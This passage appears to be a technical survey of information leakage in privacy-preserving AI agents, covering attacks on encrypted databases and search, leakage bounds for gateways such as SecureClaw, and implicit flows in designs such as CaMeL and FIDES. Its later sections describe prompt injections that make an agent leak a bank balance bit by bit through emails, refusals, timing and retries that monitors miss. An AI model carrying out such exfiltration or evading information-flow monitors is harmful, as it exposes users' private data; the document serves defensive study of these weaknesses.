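| Risk of dying | 4 | All patients at 99% of hospitals |
| Disease severity | 4 | All patients at 51% of hospitals |
| Race | 6 | At least 60% of patients at 69.5% of hospitals |
| Main diagnostic category | 25 | At least 40% of patients at 27.5% of hospitals |
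| Age | 125 | At least 10% of patients at 84.5% of hospitals |
| Length of stay | 365 | At least 83% of patients at 50% of hospitals |

Columns with few values and very unequal frequencies were the most vulnerable, since correctly matching a handful of ciphertexts reveals every row. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because most patients survive and anyone could guess that, but the attack also identifies which patients died. Length of stay was vulnerable despite its 365 possible values because most patients stay only a few days. Using a public file of Texas hospital records as the guide worked nearly as well, with a small loss of accuracy for race and diagnosis.

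Order-preserving encryption, which lets a server sort ciphertexts, revealed more. Using both frequency and order, the attack recovered at least 99 percent of patients' ages at 82.5 percent of the large hospitals.

CryptDB also replaces column names with random labels, but Naveed and colleagues could still identify many of the columns. They counted the distinct ciphertexts in each column and looked for a column in the public data with about the same number. When several columns fitted, they chose the one whose frequencies matched best. Sex and death in hospital both have two values, but the method used their frequencies to distinguish them at all 200 hospitals. Race, admission type and type of insurance each have six values, and the method picked the right column at between 116 and 152 hospitals. Hiding a schema therefore gives limited protection if the same value is always replaced by the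 same stand-in.

Developers of encrypted databases objected that the attacked set-ups were not the ones they recommended (Leyden, 2015, *Row over lab work versus real-world installations*). CryptDB does let users mark sensitive columns for stronger encryption, but the server then can't search those columns for equal values or sort them. An application that needs these operations has to download the column and do them itself. Commercial software also still offers deterministic encryption. Seah, Khu and colleagues ran leakage attacks against Always Encrypted, a Microsoft SQL Server feature that offers both deterministic and randomised columns.

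### Hashed, keyed and random references

The designer of an agent's gateway has a similar choice to make when deciding how to generate references.

A reference made by hashing the content can let an observer confirm a guess about that content. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. Nobody can work out the input from the string alone, but an observer who suspects that a reference stands for "HIV positive" can check by hashing those words in the same format and seeing whether the results match.

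When there are few possible values, the observer can try them all. A date of birth in the past century has about 36,500 possibilities. A computer making a billion guesses a second would try all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers in ten seconds. A long, unpublished contract has far too many possible wordings to guess, but someone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that the company has the same document.

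Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from computing it. Equal values still get equal references, so frequency matching works as before. An attacker who can put text into the agent's data can also test guesses without the key. He might send the agent an email whose subject is "HIV positive", see which reference the gateway assigns, and look for the same reference elsewhere. Cryptographers expect ordinary encryption to withstand an attacker who can get messages of his choice encrypted. Naveed and colleagues point out that an encryption method can meet this standard only if it uses randomness or keeps track of earlier messages.

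A fresh random reference avoids both problems. The gateway draws a long random number and records in its own table which value the number stands for. Every possible value is equally likely to receive any given number, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and seeing the reference doesn't change the observer's beliefs. The observer also can't compute the reference from a guessed value. The gateway must, however, store and protect the table.

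| How the gateway makes the reference | Can an observer confirm a guess? | Do equal values look equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of the content | Yes, by hashing the guess | Yes |
| Keyed hash or deterministic encryption | Only by getting the gateway to process the guess | Yes |
| Random ID, one for each distinct value | Only by getting the gateway to process the guess | Yes |
| Fresh random ID each time | No | No |

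### One reference in several sessions

A random reference can still reveal a lot if the gateway keeps using it. Suppose a clinic's agent refers to one patient as `p_7c1e` in every session. In three separate sessions, it passes `p_7c1e` to a tool that books brain scans, then to one that orders anti-seizure drugs, and then to one that notifies the licensing authority that someone should not drive. No session identifies the patient, but the repeated reference shows that all three concern the same person, who probably has epilepsy, much as a series of calls revealed details about MetaPhone's participants.

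A person identified in one session is also identified in every other session that uses the same reference. If a user writes "Tell Maria Lopez that her appointment has moved" and the agent passes `p_7c1e` to the messaging tool, the model provider can attach her name to every earlier session that used that reference. Creating new references for each session would prevent this. The gateway could still keep them consistent within a session so that the planner could match items that belong together.

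Oya and Kerschbaum (2021) showed in *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* that knowing which searches repeat can seriously undermine the protection of an encrypted search system.

### Recognising a search by its results

The access pattern can reveal what somebody searched for. Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, give the example of a collection of documents about baseball. Three tokens that often match the same documents are probably "New", "York" and "Yankees". "New" and "York" also occur together when a document mentions the city or the state, so the two tokens that overlap most are "New" and "York", and the third is "Yankees".

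Their attack does this for many words at once. For each pair of tokens, the attacker calculates the share of documents that match both and compares it with the share in which he would expect a given pair of words to appear together. He then looks for the assignment of words to tokens that minimizes the sum of the squared differences. Finding the best assignment is computationally infeasible for large collections, so Islam and colleagues used an approximate search that took at most 14 hours on a desktop computer.

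One test of the attack used 30,109 emails sent by employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose mail a US regulator had made public. The attacker saw 150 searches for words drawn from the 1,500 most frequent, and identified nearly 80 percent of the searches even without knowing any in advance.

This result depended on very good outside knowledge, because the expected overlaps came from the same emails that the attack targeted. David Cash and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption* (2015). According to Blackstone and colleagues, the attack recovered no searches when the outside knowledge came from separate documents. It recovered searches at a reasonable rate only when the attacker already had at least 95 percent of the client's data.

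Cash and colleagues also introduced an attack based on the number of results. If the attacker has a copy of the mail, and "merger" is the only word that appears in exactly 1,873 emails, a search that returns 1,873 emails must be for "merger". When several words share a count, the attacker eliminates candidates by checking how often each appears in the same emails as words already identified. This attack also needs a nearly complete copy. The original version recovered 40 percent of searches with 80 percent of the data, and none with 75 percent. An updated version recovered 40 percent with 75 percent of the data.

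### Do attackers have the outside knowledge they need?

Blackstone and colleagues question whether anyone would realistically hold three quarters of a client's private documents. They also found that both attacks failed completely on words that appeared in fewer than 20 Enron emails, even with a full copy of the data. People often search for unusual words like these, such as a surname or a case number. The researchers consider the attacks mainly of theoretical interest, but still a warning because attacks tend to improve.

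They then designed better attacks, which matched the identities or sizes of returned documents against the few documents the attacker already knew. With only 5 percent of the data, these attacks recovered at least a fifth of searches for frequent words, but success fell sharply for rare words, sometimes to zero. They also designed attacks in which the adversary adds files to the collection. One of these always identified its target search if the attacker could add between 4 and 16 kilobytes of text. Anyone who knows an email address can add text to a private archive by sending a message, and prompt injection relies on the same access.

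Later attacks require even less outside knowledge, but they still require some. *Query Recovery from Easy to Hard* (2024) describes an attack that first identifies the most frequent words, which are easier to recover even when a system has countermeasures, and then uses them to work out the others. Hoover, Ng and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the queries and data from encrypted databases that support SQL queries, using only information about how the underlying data were distributed.

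The study most relevant to agents concerns vector search, which many AI systems use to find documents similar in meaning to a question. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which the server can read no text, only the IDs of the records that each query returns. A query tends to return records on similar subjects together. To score any two records, the attacker divides the number of queries that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If two queries returned both records and one more returned only the second, the score is 2/3. Records that have high scores with one another probably share a subject.

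The groups have no names at first, because nothing in the IDs distinguishes cardiology from dermatology. To name them, the attacker needs either the labels of a few records or a rough idea of how common each subject is. With labels for 1 percent of records, the attack correctly labelled 84.3, 64.9, 47.0 and 27.8 percent of records on four datasets. With only the subjects' proportions, it correctly labelled 66.9 percent of a set of news articles and 36.1 percent of questions from Yahoo Answers. The attack works even if the IDs are completely random, as long as they stay the same from one query to the next.

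The objection about outside knowledge is strong against the early attacks on keyword search, but much weaker against attacks on deterministic encryption, where five-year-old statistics from other hospitals were enough. For vector search, the strength of the objection depends on the data.

### What applies to agents

Some tasks require a planner to detect when two hidden values are equal, such as grouping invoices by customer or matching patients across tables. Giving equal values the same reference would make this possible, but it would also reveal how often each value occurs, as a deterministic column in CryptDB does. The gateway could avoid this by doing the grouping itself and returning only the result, although the group sizes may still reveal information.

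An agent's model provider has some advantages over the attackers in these studies. Most agents show it the column names, which CryptDB hid, so it doesn't have to identify columns by counting their values. It also sees the user's request in plain language, so it doesn't need to recover the search terms. Attacks on keyword search matter more for whoever hosts the storage behind the gateway. A language model has probably also learned roughly how common many diseases are, which the attacker in the clinic example had to look up.

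But the provider usually has much less data to count. Each hospital database had thousands of patients, while an agent's transcript may contain a dozen references. Among ten patients from the example clinic, the expected number with HIV is 0.3, so frequencies would reveal almost nothing. Combining thousands of sessions would help only if references stayed the same across sessions. In FIDES, even two results with the same content get different names.

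For these reasons, the recovery rates from encrypted databases can't be used as estimates for agents. The telephone study may be a closer guide when references are new and random, because its inferences depended on whom people called. If an agent passes a new random ID to a tool named `refill_hiv_medication`, the tool's name still reveals the likely diagnosis.

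## How can the remaining leakage be measured?

Researchers measure an agent's leakage in two main ways. Some prove a limit on what any observer could learn. Others run an agent, record what an observer would see and count the secrets in it. These approaches can give very different numbers for the same system. For SecureClaw, the design that replaces invoices and other protected data with references, Ma and Schmid give a bound that can be as small as 3 in 10^29 for guessed references, an average of 0.287 for planning summaries and a leak rate of 3.23 percent for what the agent writes.

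### Guessing a reference

The smallest number comes from a proof about a simplified SecureClaw, in which the runtime (the model and the agent software around it) receives references but no planning summaries. The attacker controls the runtime completely and can request protected records, pass references around and guess references the gateway never gave him. He wins if he can tell which of two secret values a reference stands for.

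The leakage function for this case lists what the attacker receives anyway:

- the reference IDs that the gateway has issued to the runtime
- non-sensitive metadata about types
- expiry times
- the policy engine's decisions to allow or refuse requests
- the fixed recovery messages that follow a refusal

Ma and Schmid prove that a simulator with only this list could imitate everything the attacker sees, with an error of at most:

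min(1, q × N ÷ 2^κ) + ε

Here q is the number of guesses, N is the number of references in use at any one time and κ is the length of an ID in bits. The last term, ε, is zero if the gateway generates truly random IDs. If it derives them from a secret key, ε is the advantage an attacker could have in telling them from random ones.

The runtime never receives a protected value directly, so the real and simulated records can differ only if the attacker guesses a live ID and uses it. A single guess matches one of the N live IDs with probability N ÷ 2^κ, so the probability that any of q guesses succeeds is at most qN ÷ 2^κ.

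With a million guesses, 10,000 live references and 128-bit IDs, the first term is 10^10 ÷ 2^128, or about 3 × 10^−29. With 64-bit IDs it would be about 5 × 10^−10, which is also negligible. With 32-bit IDs (eight hexadecimal characters), there would be only 4.3 billion possible IDs, fewer than the 10^10 pairs of guesses and live references, so the bound would be 1 and guarantee nothing.

Guessing is therefore unlikely to work if IDs are long enough. A more likely failure is that the gateway misses a sensitive field and passes its value to the model. The proof assumes that this never happens, so Ma and Schmid measured the effect of breaking that assumption by making the gateway miss protected fields at random. Protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios when it missed about 1 percent of those fields, and in 85 when it missed about 20 percent. The opposite mistake, hiding up to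 20 percent of the harmless fields as well as the protected ones, caused no leaks, and the agent still completed about 82 percent of its tasks.

### What the proof leaves out

Like the proofs for encrypted databases, this one doesn't cover what the permitted leakage reveals. It shows that an attacker can't tell two secrets apart, but only if their metadata are identical. An attacker can immediately tell a reference of type `biopsy_result` from one of type `flu_vaccination`, and this doesn't violate the guarantee because types are on the list of permitted leakage.

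The list also includes policy decisions. If a company's policy prohibited payments over $10,000, the decision would reveal whether a hidden amount exceeded that limit, and the proof would allow that disclosure.

Much therefore depends on which metadata the designers call non-sensitive. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), which concerns gateways that relay requests to hosted models, uses a broader leakage function that includes the lengths, directions and times of traffic, and all visible fields "whether or not they were intended to be informative". This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, though it doesn't reduce what the system leaks.

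The choice matters because a value's size can depend on its content. If a biopsy field contains either "benign" or "malignant", a size of six or nine characters reveals the result. Yet Ma and Schmid state that output consisting only of metadata cannot be used to distinguish secrets, and they include size in their example of such output, "type, size, TTL, sink list". TTL is the time until a reference expires, and sinks are the places where its value may go.

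The claim would be correct if the gateway padded every value to the same length. It would also be correct if Ma and Schmid compared only values of equal size, as their definition requires when size is part of the permitted leakage. But the zero result would then follow from the choice of pairs and wouldn't show that size is harmless. Their formal leakage function doesn't mention size.

*Trident* (2026), a design that limits how far untrusted text can steer a planner, avoids the problem by hiding a stored text's length along with its contents. When the planner learns the length of a list, *Trident* counts that information against a budget.

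### Comparing two summaries

The deployed version of SecureClaw also releases planning summaries, which the proof for references alone doesn't cover. Ma and Schmid measure the additional leakage with total variation distance, which compares how likely each possible summary is under two different secrets:

Δ = ½ × the sum, over all possible summaries, of |probability under secret A − probability under secret B|

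Suppose a system labels one invoice "urgent" 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and otherwise labels them "routine". The probabilities differ by 0.3 for each label, so the total variation distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. An observer who initially considers the two invoices equally likely and then sees one label can identify which invoice it came from at most (1 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 65 percent, of the time.

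SecureClaw produces its summaries with fixed rules, so the distance between two records is 0 if their summaries are identical and 1 if the summaries differ by even one character.

An agent may read many records, and small differences can add up. For *m* reads, Ma and Schmid prove that the attacker's advantage is at most:

min(1, Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) + 2 × (the guessing bound for references)

The proof switches the summaries from one set of secrets to the other, one at a time, and each switch adds at most that summary's distance to the advantage. Ten reads with a distance of 0.05 each could therefore give an advantage of up to 0.5. A single read with a distance of 1 makes the bound useless, because an advantage can never exceed 1.

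Adding the distances is valid only if the summaries don't share hidden information about earlier reads. SecureClaw therefore restarts its numbering of replaced identifiers at every read, so that a label such as `EMAIL_REF_3` doesn't link two records.

Ma and Schmid built 122 pairs of inputs in 19 categories to find out which secrets the summaries reveal. The two inputs in each pair differed in exactly one sensitive place.

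| What differed | Pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses of senders, participants or counterparties | 24 | 0 |
| Bank account numbers | 12 | 0 |
| Web addresses and domains | 10 | 0 |
| Disguised addresses, or numbering on a second read | 9 | 0 |
| Free text within the first 512 characters | 12 | 1 |
| Subject lines | 6 | 1 |
| One of the first eight items in a list | 8 | 1 |
| Counterparties' names in plain text | 6 | 1 |
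| Malformed identifiers | 3 | 1 |
| Text or items beyond the length limits | 22 | 0 |
| Suspicious text that the gateway strips out | 10 | 0 |

Every pair was either fully distinguishable or not distinguishable at all, so the average of 0.287 is the share of pairs whose summaries differed (35 of 122), not an attacker's chance of learning a secret. The average also depends on the mix of tests. It would fall to 0.26 if each category had equal weight, and rise to 0.52 without the 55 pairs in the first four rows.

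Ma and Schmid warn that the average is not a worst-case bound and should not replace the sum of distances in the theorem. The results are more useful when broken down by category. They show that SecureClaw hides which email address a record contains but reveals a name typed into a sentence.

A distance of 0 applies only to the change tested. Swapping one participant's address for another leaves the summary unchanged, but adding a participant would probably change it, because another token would appear in the list. A distance of 1 doesn't indicate how much harm a disclosure could do, since a changed lunch time and a changed diagnosis both count as 1.

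### Measuring leakage in bits

Total variation distance compares two secrets, but an attacker often has to choose among many. Quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much programs reveal about their secret inputs, has a measure for this case. It starts from vulnerability, which lecture slides from Boston University define as the probability that a rational attacker guesses a secret in one try. The attacker will guess the most likely value, so vulnerability equals that value's probability.

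*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) sets out how to calculate vulnerability after the attacker has seen something. For each possible observation, take the probability of the likeliest secret, then average these probabilities according to how often each observation occurs. Min-entropy leakage compares the vulnerability before and after:

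leakage in bits = log₂(vulnerability after ÷ vulnerability before)

Each bit of leakage doubles the chance that an observer's first guess is right. Suppose a file belongs to one of eight equally likely departments, and one component of its path names the department. Seeing the path raises the observer's chance of guessing the department correctly from one in eight to certainty, so the component leaks log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

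| Situation | Before | After | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path names one of eight equally likely departments | 12.5% | 100% | 3 bits |
| The same, but one file in ten is in a random wrong folder | 12.5% | 90% | 2.85 bits |
| The path names only a division containing four of the eight | 12.5% | 25% | 1 bit |
| The path names the department, but half of all files are from engineering and the other seven departments share the rest equally | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |

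The last row shows a weakness of the measure. The path reveals the department as completely as in the first row, but the leakage is lower because "engineering" was already a good guess. For a file from the legal department, the probability the observer assigns to the right answer still rises from 7 percent to 100 percent.

The problem is worse for rare, sensitive facts. In the clinic from the previous section, 3 percent of patients had HIV. Someone who guessed "no HIV" for every patient would be right 97 percent of the time. Revealing every patient's status would therefore leak only log₂(1 ÷ 0.97), or about 0.04 bits per patient.

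A generalisation called g-leakage can correct for this by letting the analyst specify how much each correct guess is worth to the attacker. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines it formally. If identifying a patient with HIV is worth 32 times as much as identifying one without it, the same disclosure leaks about 1 bit. The result depends on the values the analyst chooses, but any judgement about which leaks matter also depends on such choices.

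Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of information, can mislead in another way. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. One reveals the whole secret about one time in eight. The other always reveals only the last nine bits. By Shannon entropy, the second program leaks more, although an attacker's chance of guessing the whole secret is more than 1 in 8 with the first program and only 1 in 2^55 with the second. By min-entropy, the first leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9. An agent that usually hides a file but sometimes prints all of it in an error message resembles the first program.

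### Using bits as a budget

Calculating leakage exactly requires knowing how likely each secret is, but counting the possible outputs gives an upper limit without that knowledge. If there are only *k* possible outputs, seeing one can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret on the first try by at most *k*, so the leakage is at most log₂ *k* bits.

*Trident* applies this kind of counting while the agent runs. When the planner queries hidden text, trusted code counts the query as log₂ of the number of permitted answers, in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as about 1.58 bits. Learning whether a call succeeded counts as another bit if the outcome could depend on hidden data. The count is the same whichever answer comes back, because a count that varied with the answer would itself reveal something.

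If everything else stays fixed, an attacker who writes the untrusted text can choose among at most 2^*b* sequences of visible actions, where *b* is the total budget in bits. A budget of ten bits would allow at most 1,024 sequences, and a budget of zero would allow only one.

But this bound limits the attacker's influence over the agent, not what the planner learns about the user. *Trident* shows the planner trusted content in full without counting it against the budget, and that content includes the user's private files if an administrator has declared them trusted. A planner with a budget of zero might therefore read all of them. To limit disclosure, the system would have to count private data, untrusted data and everything else the planner can see.

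### Recognising a file from its metadata

Theoretical limits on leakage can be much higher than what an attacker achieves in practice, so some researchers test an actual attack. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides file names, paths and text from a cloud planner. The planner sees only a coarse description of each file, with fields such as type, role and sensitivity. In 60 synthetic tasks containing passwords, personal data and other secrets, none of the secrets appeared verbatim in what the planner received.

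Yu and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could identify files. They gave a simulated attacker one file's description and 15 candidate files, and had it pick the best match. If each candidate is equally likely at first, the accuracy converts to log₂(accuracy × 15) bits, with a maximum of 3.91.

| Fields the attacker used | Correct matches | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 6.6% | 0 bits |
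| File type | 33.5% | 2.33 bits |
| File type and role, such as "authentication module" | 78.6% | 3.56 bits |
| All the disclosed fields tested | 94.1% | 3.82 bits |

A system can therefore score perfectly on literal disclosure while its metadata reveal almost everything about which file is which. The attacker had considerable help, because it knew the candidates and could compare their fields with the description. The test also ran without PlanTwin's limits on total disclosure. But a better attacker might outperform simple matching, so the figures in bits are minimum estimates for this set-up. Accuracy stayed above 88 percent when the number of candidates was doubled to 30.

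Under PlanTwin's normal limits, each disclosed field uses part of a disclosure budget, such as 0.5 for a file's type, 2 for its role and 3 for a link to another file. These amounts reflect the designers' judgement of how identifying each field is, and Yu and colleagues don't present them as an information-theoretic guarantee. Their "normalised leakage" is the share of the budget that the system uses. When they raised the budget by half, the score fell from 0.626 to 0.466 because the same disclosures used a smaller share of it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less leakage.

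### Counting secrets in transcripts

The simplest empirical method is to plant secrets in an agent's data and search its transcript for them. Xia and Park distinguish three kinds of leakage in their tests of SlotGuard, the system that rewrites file paths and credentials before they reach a model provider:

- **Literal leakage:** the original value appears in the transcript.
- **Categorical leakage:** the label on a replacement reveals what kind of value it hides, as `__API_KEY_abc__` does.
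- **Reconstructive leakage:** an observer can recover a value from what remains, for example by joining two halves of a password.

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 sessions and compared several ways of replacing them. Labelled placeholders and realistic fake credentials each left 23.5 percent of the credentials exposed, because neither method caught credentials split into parts. Every session contained at least one split credential, so the leak rate by session was 100 percent.

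Categorical leakage was 100 percent for the placeholders and zero for the fakes, but this measure counts only explicit labels. A fake key with the same prefix and length as the original may still show which service the original belongs to. Xia and Park also didn't test a capable attacker who tries to reconstruct the hidden values, so their reconstructive measure may miss some leaks.

A search of the transcript doesn't show how much private data the agent was handling. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore record, for each trial, both the private items that the agent selects internally and the items that an attacker can recover from its visible output. They report how often the attacker recovers at least one item and how often the attacker recovers every selected item. If an agent retrieves four medical records and its answer reveals only one,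 the trial counts towards the first rate but not the second.

The share of trials that leak at least one item can be much larger than the share that leak all of them. When GPT-4o answered questions from a small set of retrieved documents, the attacker recovered at least one item in 80 percent of trials but never recovered every item. When GPT-4o passed private items to a tool, the tool's arguments revealed at least one item in 99 percent of trials and all of them in 49 percent. Agents with a memory of earlier records revealed everything they selected in every trial, with all five models tested.

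Selecting more data doesn't always make leakage more complete. When MiniMax-M2.5 had to retrieve four documents instead of two, the attacker recovered at least one item in every trial, but recovered all of them in only 6 percent of trials, down from 21 percent.

These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they can't predict how much an agent would reveal in ordinary use. When Huang and colleagues removed explicit requests for private data from the prompts in the tool tests, the share of trials with any leak fell below 7 percent for every model.

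Exact matching also misses paraphrases. Huang and colleagues examined 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 revealed private information, but an exact search had caught only 88 of those 100. An output that describes a patient's condition in different words could be just as useful to an attacker.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents disclose sensitive conclusions that don't appear in any single record and can be drawn only by combining several tool results. A search for known strings can't detect such conclusions, so the researchers used a language model as a judge. Its judgements of task completion and leakage agreed with a manual review 90.3 percent of the time.

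Timing also matters because an early leak gives an attacker more opportunity to use it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines three measures: the share of sensitive items leaked, the share of runs with any leak, and leak velocity, which reflects how early in a conversation the leak happens.

A test can also miss leakage by showing the observer too little. In *PrivacyGuard* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the planner may keep and combine everything it receives during a session. But the audit of released data gives a fixed reader only one cleaned instruction or screenshot at a time, so the audit can't detect a secret that is revealed only by comparing several screenshots.

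SecureClaw's leak rate of 3.23 percent has a similar limitation. Protected information leaked in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios, 15 times in the agent's final answer and once in a message between agents. The test also checked shared memory and found no leaks there. It didn't count information the model received in a planning summary unless that information then appeared in one of those three places. If a summary included an invoice amount of $4,200 and the agent never repeated it, the test would record no leak, although the model's provider would have received the amount.

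## What do an agent's actions reveal about values it never read?

An agent can reveal a value without writing it anywhere. If it creates a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, anyone who sees the new entry can infer that somebody asked for one. Searching the agent's messages for secrets would not detect this leak.

### Tasks that need an answer from the data

A planner that sees only references can forward three emails, but it can't decide about the calendar entry. Costa and colleagues call the first task data-independent and the second data-dependent. Suppose one mailbox contains a meeting request, another doesn't, and both produce the reference `#read_emails_0`. The planner's conversation history is identical in both cases, so it has no basis for acting differently, and any choice it makes will be wrong for one of the mailboxes. Some information about the emails has to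 reach whatever decides the next step, even if only a yes or no.

Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by hand to see how often this happens.

| Environment | Passing references is enough | A quarantined model must also process text | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

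In more than two fifths of the banking and Slack tasks, the correct calls or final answer depends on the stored data, so anyone who sees them may learn something about that data.

Who learns the yes or no answer depends on the design. FIDES returns it to the planner, so the company that hosts the planner's model receives it too. CaMeL's planner writes both branches of the program in advance and trusted software chooses between them, so the company hosting the model need not learn which one ran. But if one branch sends an email, the recipient can tell that branch ran.

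### Branches, loops and refusals

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that manages a customer's bank account. An attacker injects an instruction for the agent to email them if the balance exceeds a threshold. The email contains a fixed phrase and no figures, but its arrival shows that the balance is above the threshold. If the attacker knows that the agent ran the check, the absence of an email shows that the balance is at or below the threshold. This is an implicit flow, and it reveals at most one bit.

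Loops can reveal more. When an agent sends one reminder for each overdue invoice, anyone who can count the reminders learns how many invoices are overdue. If that number could be anything from 0 to 7, the count has eight possible values and reveals up to 3 bits.

Refusals and error messages can also depend on hidden data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent whose user has a private setting that grants or withholds an internal tool. An injected email tells the agent to call the tool. The attacker can't see what the tool does, but he can learn the setting if an error message or a public log shows which tool the monitor refused.

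Timing can reveal one bit of information even when the messages are identical. In another of Dongol's models, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and the monitor allows one message with that text. An injection makes the agent try to send a private value first. If the value differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks it and the agent sends the reply as planned. If the value matches, the injected message goes out and uses up the approval. The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, but one step earlier when the private value matches.

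### From one bit to a whole value

A single bit about a bank balance may do little harm, but repeated runs can reveal the exact balance. A balance in whole dollars from 0 to 1,048,575 is a 20-bit value, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. Suppose someone can repeat the check with a different threshold each time. A threshold in the middle of the range leaves 524,288 possible balances, and a second in the middle of those leaves 262,144. After ten runs, 1,024 remain, and after 20 runs, only one remains.

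The number of runs needed depends on which questions the attacker can ask. If each run tested only whether the balance equalled one particular amount, he would need about 524,000 runs on average. If he couldn't change the question at all, he would learn nothing more from further runs as long as the balance stayed the same.

In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld tested Jif, a version of Java that checks programs for information leaks. Jif accepted a program that leaked information only through whether it finished. By running the program repeatedly with new inputs, they extracted about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer, enough to recover a credit card number within a minute. They propose preventing attacker-controlled and secret data from jointly affecting whether a program finishes.

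If an agent acts on every incoming email, a stranger may be able to trigger a new run with each message he sends. Automatic retries can also produce repeated runs. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's information-flow monitor runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the monitor doesn't track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and each new attempt can reveal another bit. CaMeL censors the error messages it carries from one attempt to the next, but this gives no formal guarantee.

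### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer proposed a standard that would rule out all these leaks in 1982. Under noninterference, changing a program's secret inputs must not change its public outputs. A weaker version, termination-insensitive noninterference, compares only runs that finish:

if M₁ ≈ M₂ and both runs finish, then P(M₁) ≈ P(M₂)

P is the program, M₁ and M₂ are two possible starting states, and ≈ means that two states agree on everything public. The stricter version drops the condition that both runs finish and counts failing to finish as a visible result. The balance example violates both versions because two accounts that differ only in their hidden balances should produce the same public result, but the agent sends an email for only one of them.

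The weaker version is popular because it is much easier to enforce. A strict checker may have to reject every loop whose length depends on a secret, since it can't easily prove that the loop will end. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) finds that all existing mechanisms that allow deliberate releases tolerate leaks through whether a program finishes. This tolerance usually covers leaks through the security monitor's interventions. For instance, *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) treats a program that the monitor stops like one that never finishes.

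This tolerance can leak more than one bit per run when a program produces output along the way, although researchers often described one bit as the maximum. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed this in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. Their example program counts up from zero, publishes each number and hangs when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Leading checkers accepted programs of this kind.

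Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker can't do much better than such a brute-force search in a single run. The search would never finish in practice for a random 128-bit key, but the values an agent handles are often much easier to find. Finding a 20-bit balance takes at most about a million outputs, and finding a diagnosis from a list of 25 takes at most 25.

For agents, noninterference can also be too strict. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability from their calendar. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it.

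### The branch that does not run

A monitor that labels data while a program runs also has difficulty because a secret can affect a variable that the program doesn't change. For example, a program might set a public flag to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the hidden balance is above $10,000.

| Hidden balance | What the program does | Flag | Label on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Changes the flag in a branch that depends on the secret | "yes" | Secret |
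| $5,000 | Skips the change | "no" | Public |

A monitor that labels only the assignments the program executes never labels the skipped one. The flag stays public, but its value shows that the balance is at most $10,000. A program with a second flag that depends on the first can finish normally for both balances and leave a public value that distinguishes them, which violates even termination-insensitive noninterference.

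Fenton described a leak of this kind in 1974, and Garby and colleagues found the same weakness in CaMeL's interpreter. The standard remedy is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable in a branch that depends on a secret. Stopping can still reveal one bit, but termination-insensitive noninterference permits that.

### Stricter tracking, small answers and proof

CaMeL's strict mode addresses implicit flows by labelling values with the conditions that control them, as well as the data they came from. In the simple balance example, the interpreter refuses to send the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. The protection can fail if the interpreter misses a condition, which is why the skipped branch and the retry loop matter.

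FIDES deliberately allows some small leaks. It doesn't track secrets through branches, and its labels record whether a value is a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence the calendar, because the answer carries only one bit. Costa and colleagues describe this allowance but didn't use it in their experiments.

The type label doesn't record how many answers the planner has received. FIDES's labels form a mathematical structure called a lattice, in which combining a label with itself leaves it unchanged. A conversation with 20 yes-or-no answers therefore has the same type label as one with a single answer, although it can reveal 20 bits. A running budget like *Trident*'s would include all 20. Garby and colleagues add that when FIDES lets a small value through, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it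 was an intended release or a leak.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to detect implicit flows by asking a language model, before a sensitive tool call, whether the agent would still make the call if neutral text replaced a suspicious source. If the model judges that it wouldn't, the system raises an alert. Without this step, the system missed substantially more implicit flows. But the check relies on a model's judgement, so passing it doesn't rule out a leak.

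Garby and colleagues developed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to provide a proof. Every value and every conversation with a model has a label. Code that a model generates runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a branch that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program.

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so the main theorem compares the probabilities of public results. It shows that a secret can affect these probabilities only by affecting whether the program finishes. The total variation distance between the public results for two secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If an agent fails to finish 4 percent of the time with one secret and 6 percent with another, the distance is at most 0.05.

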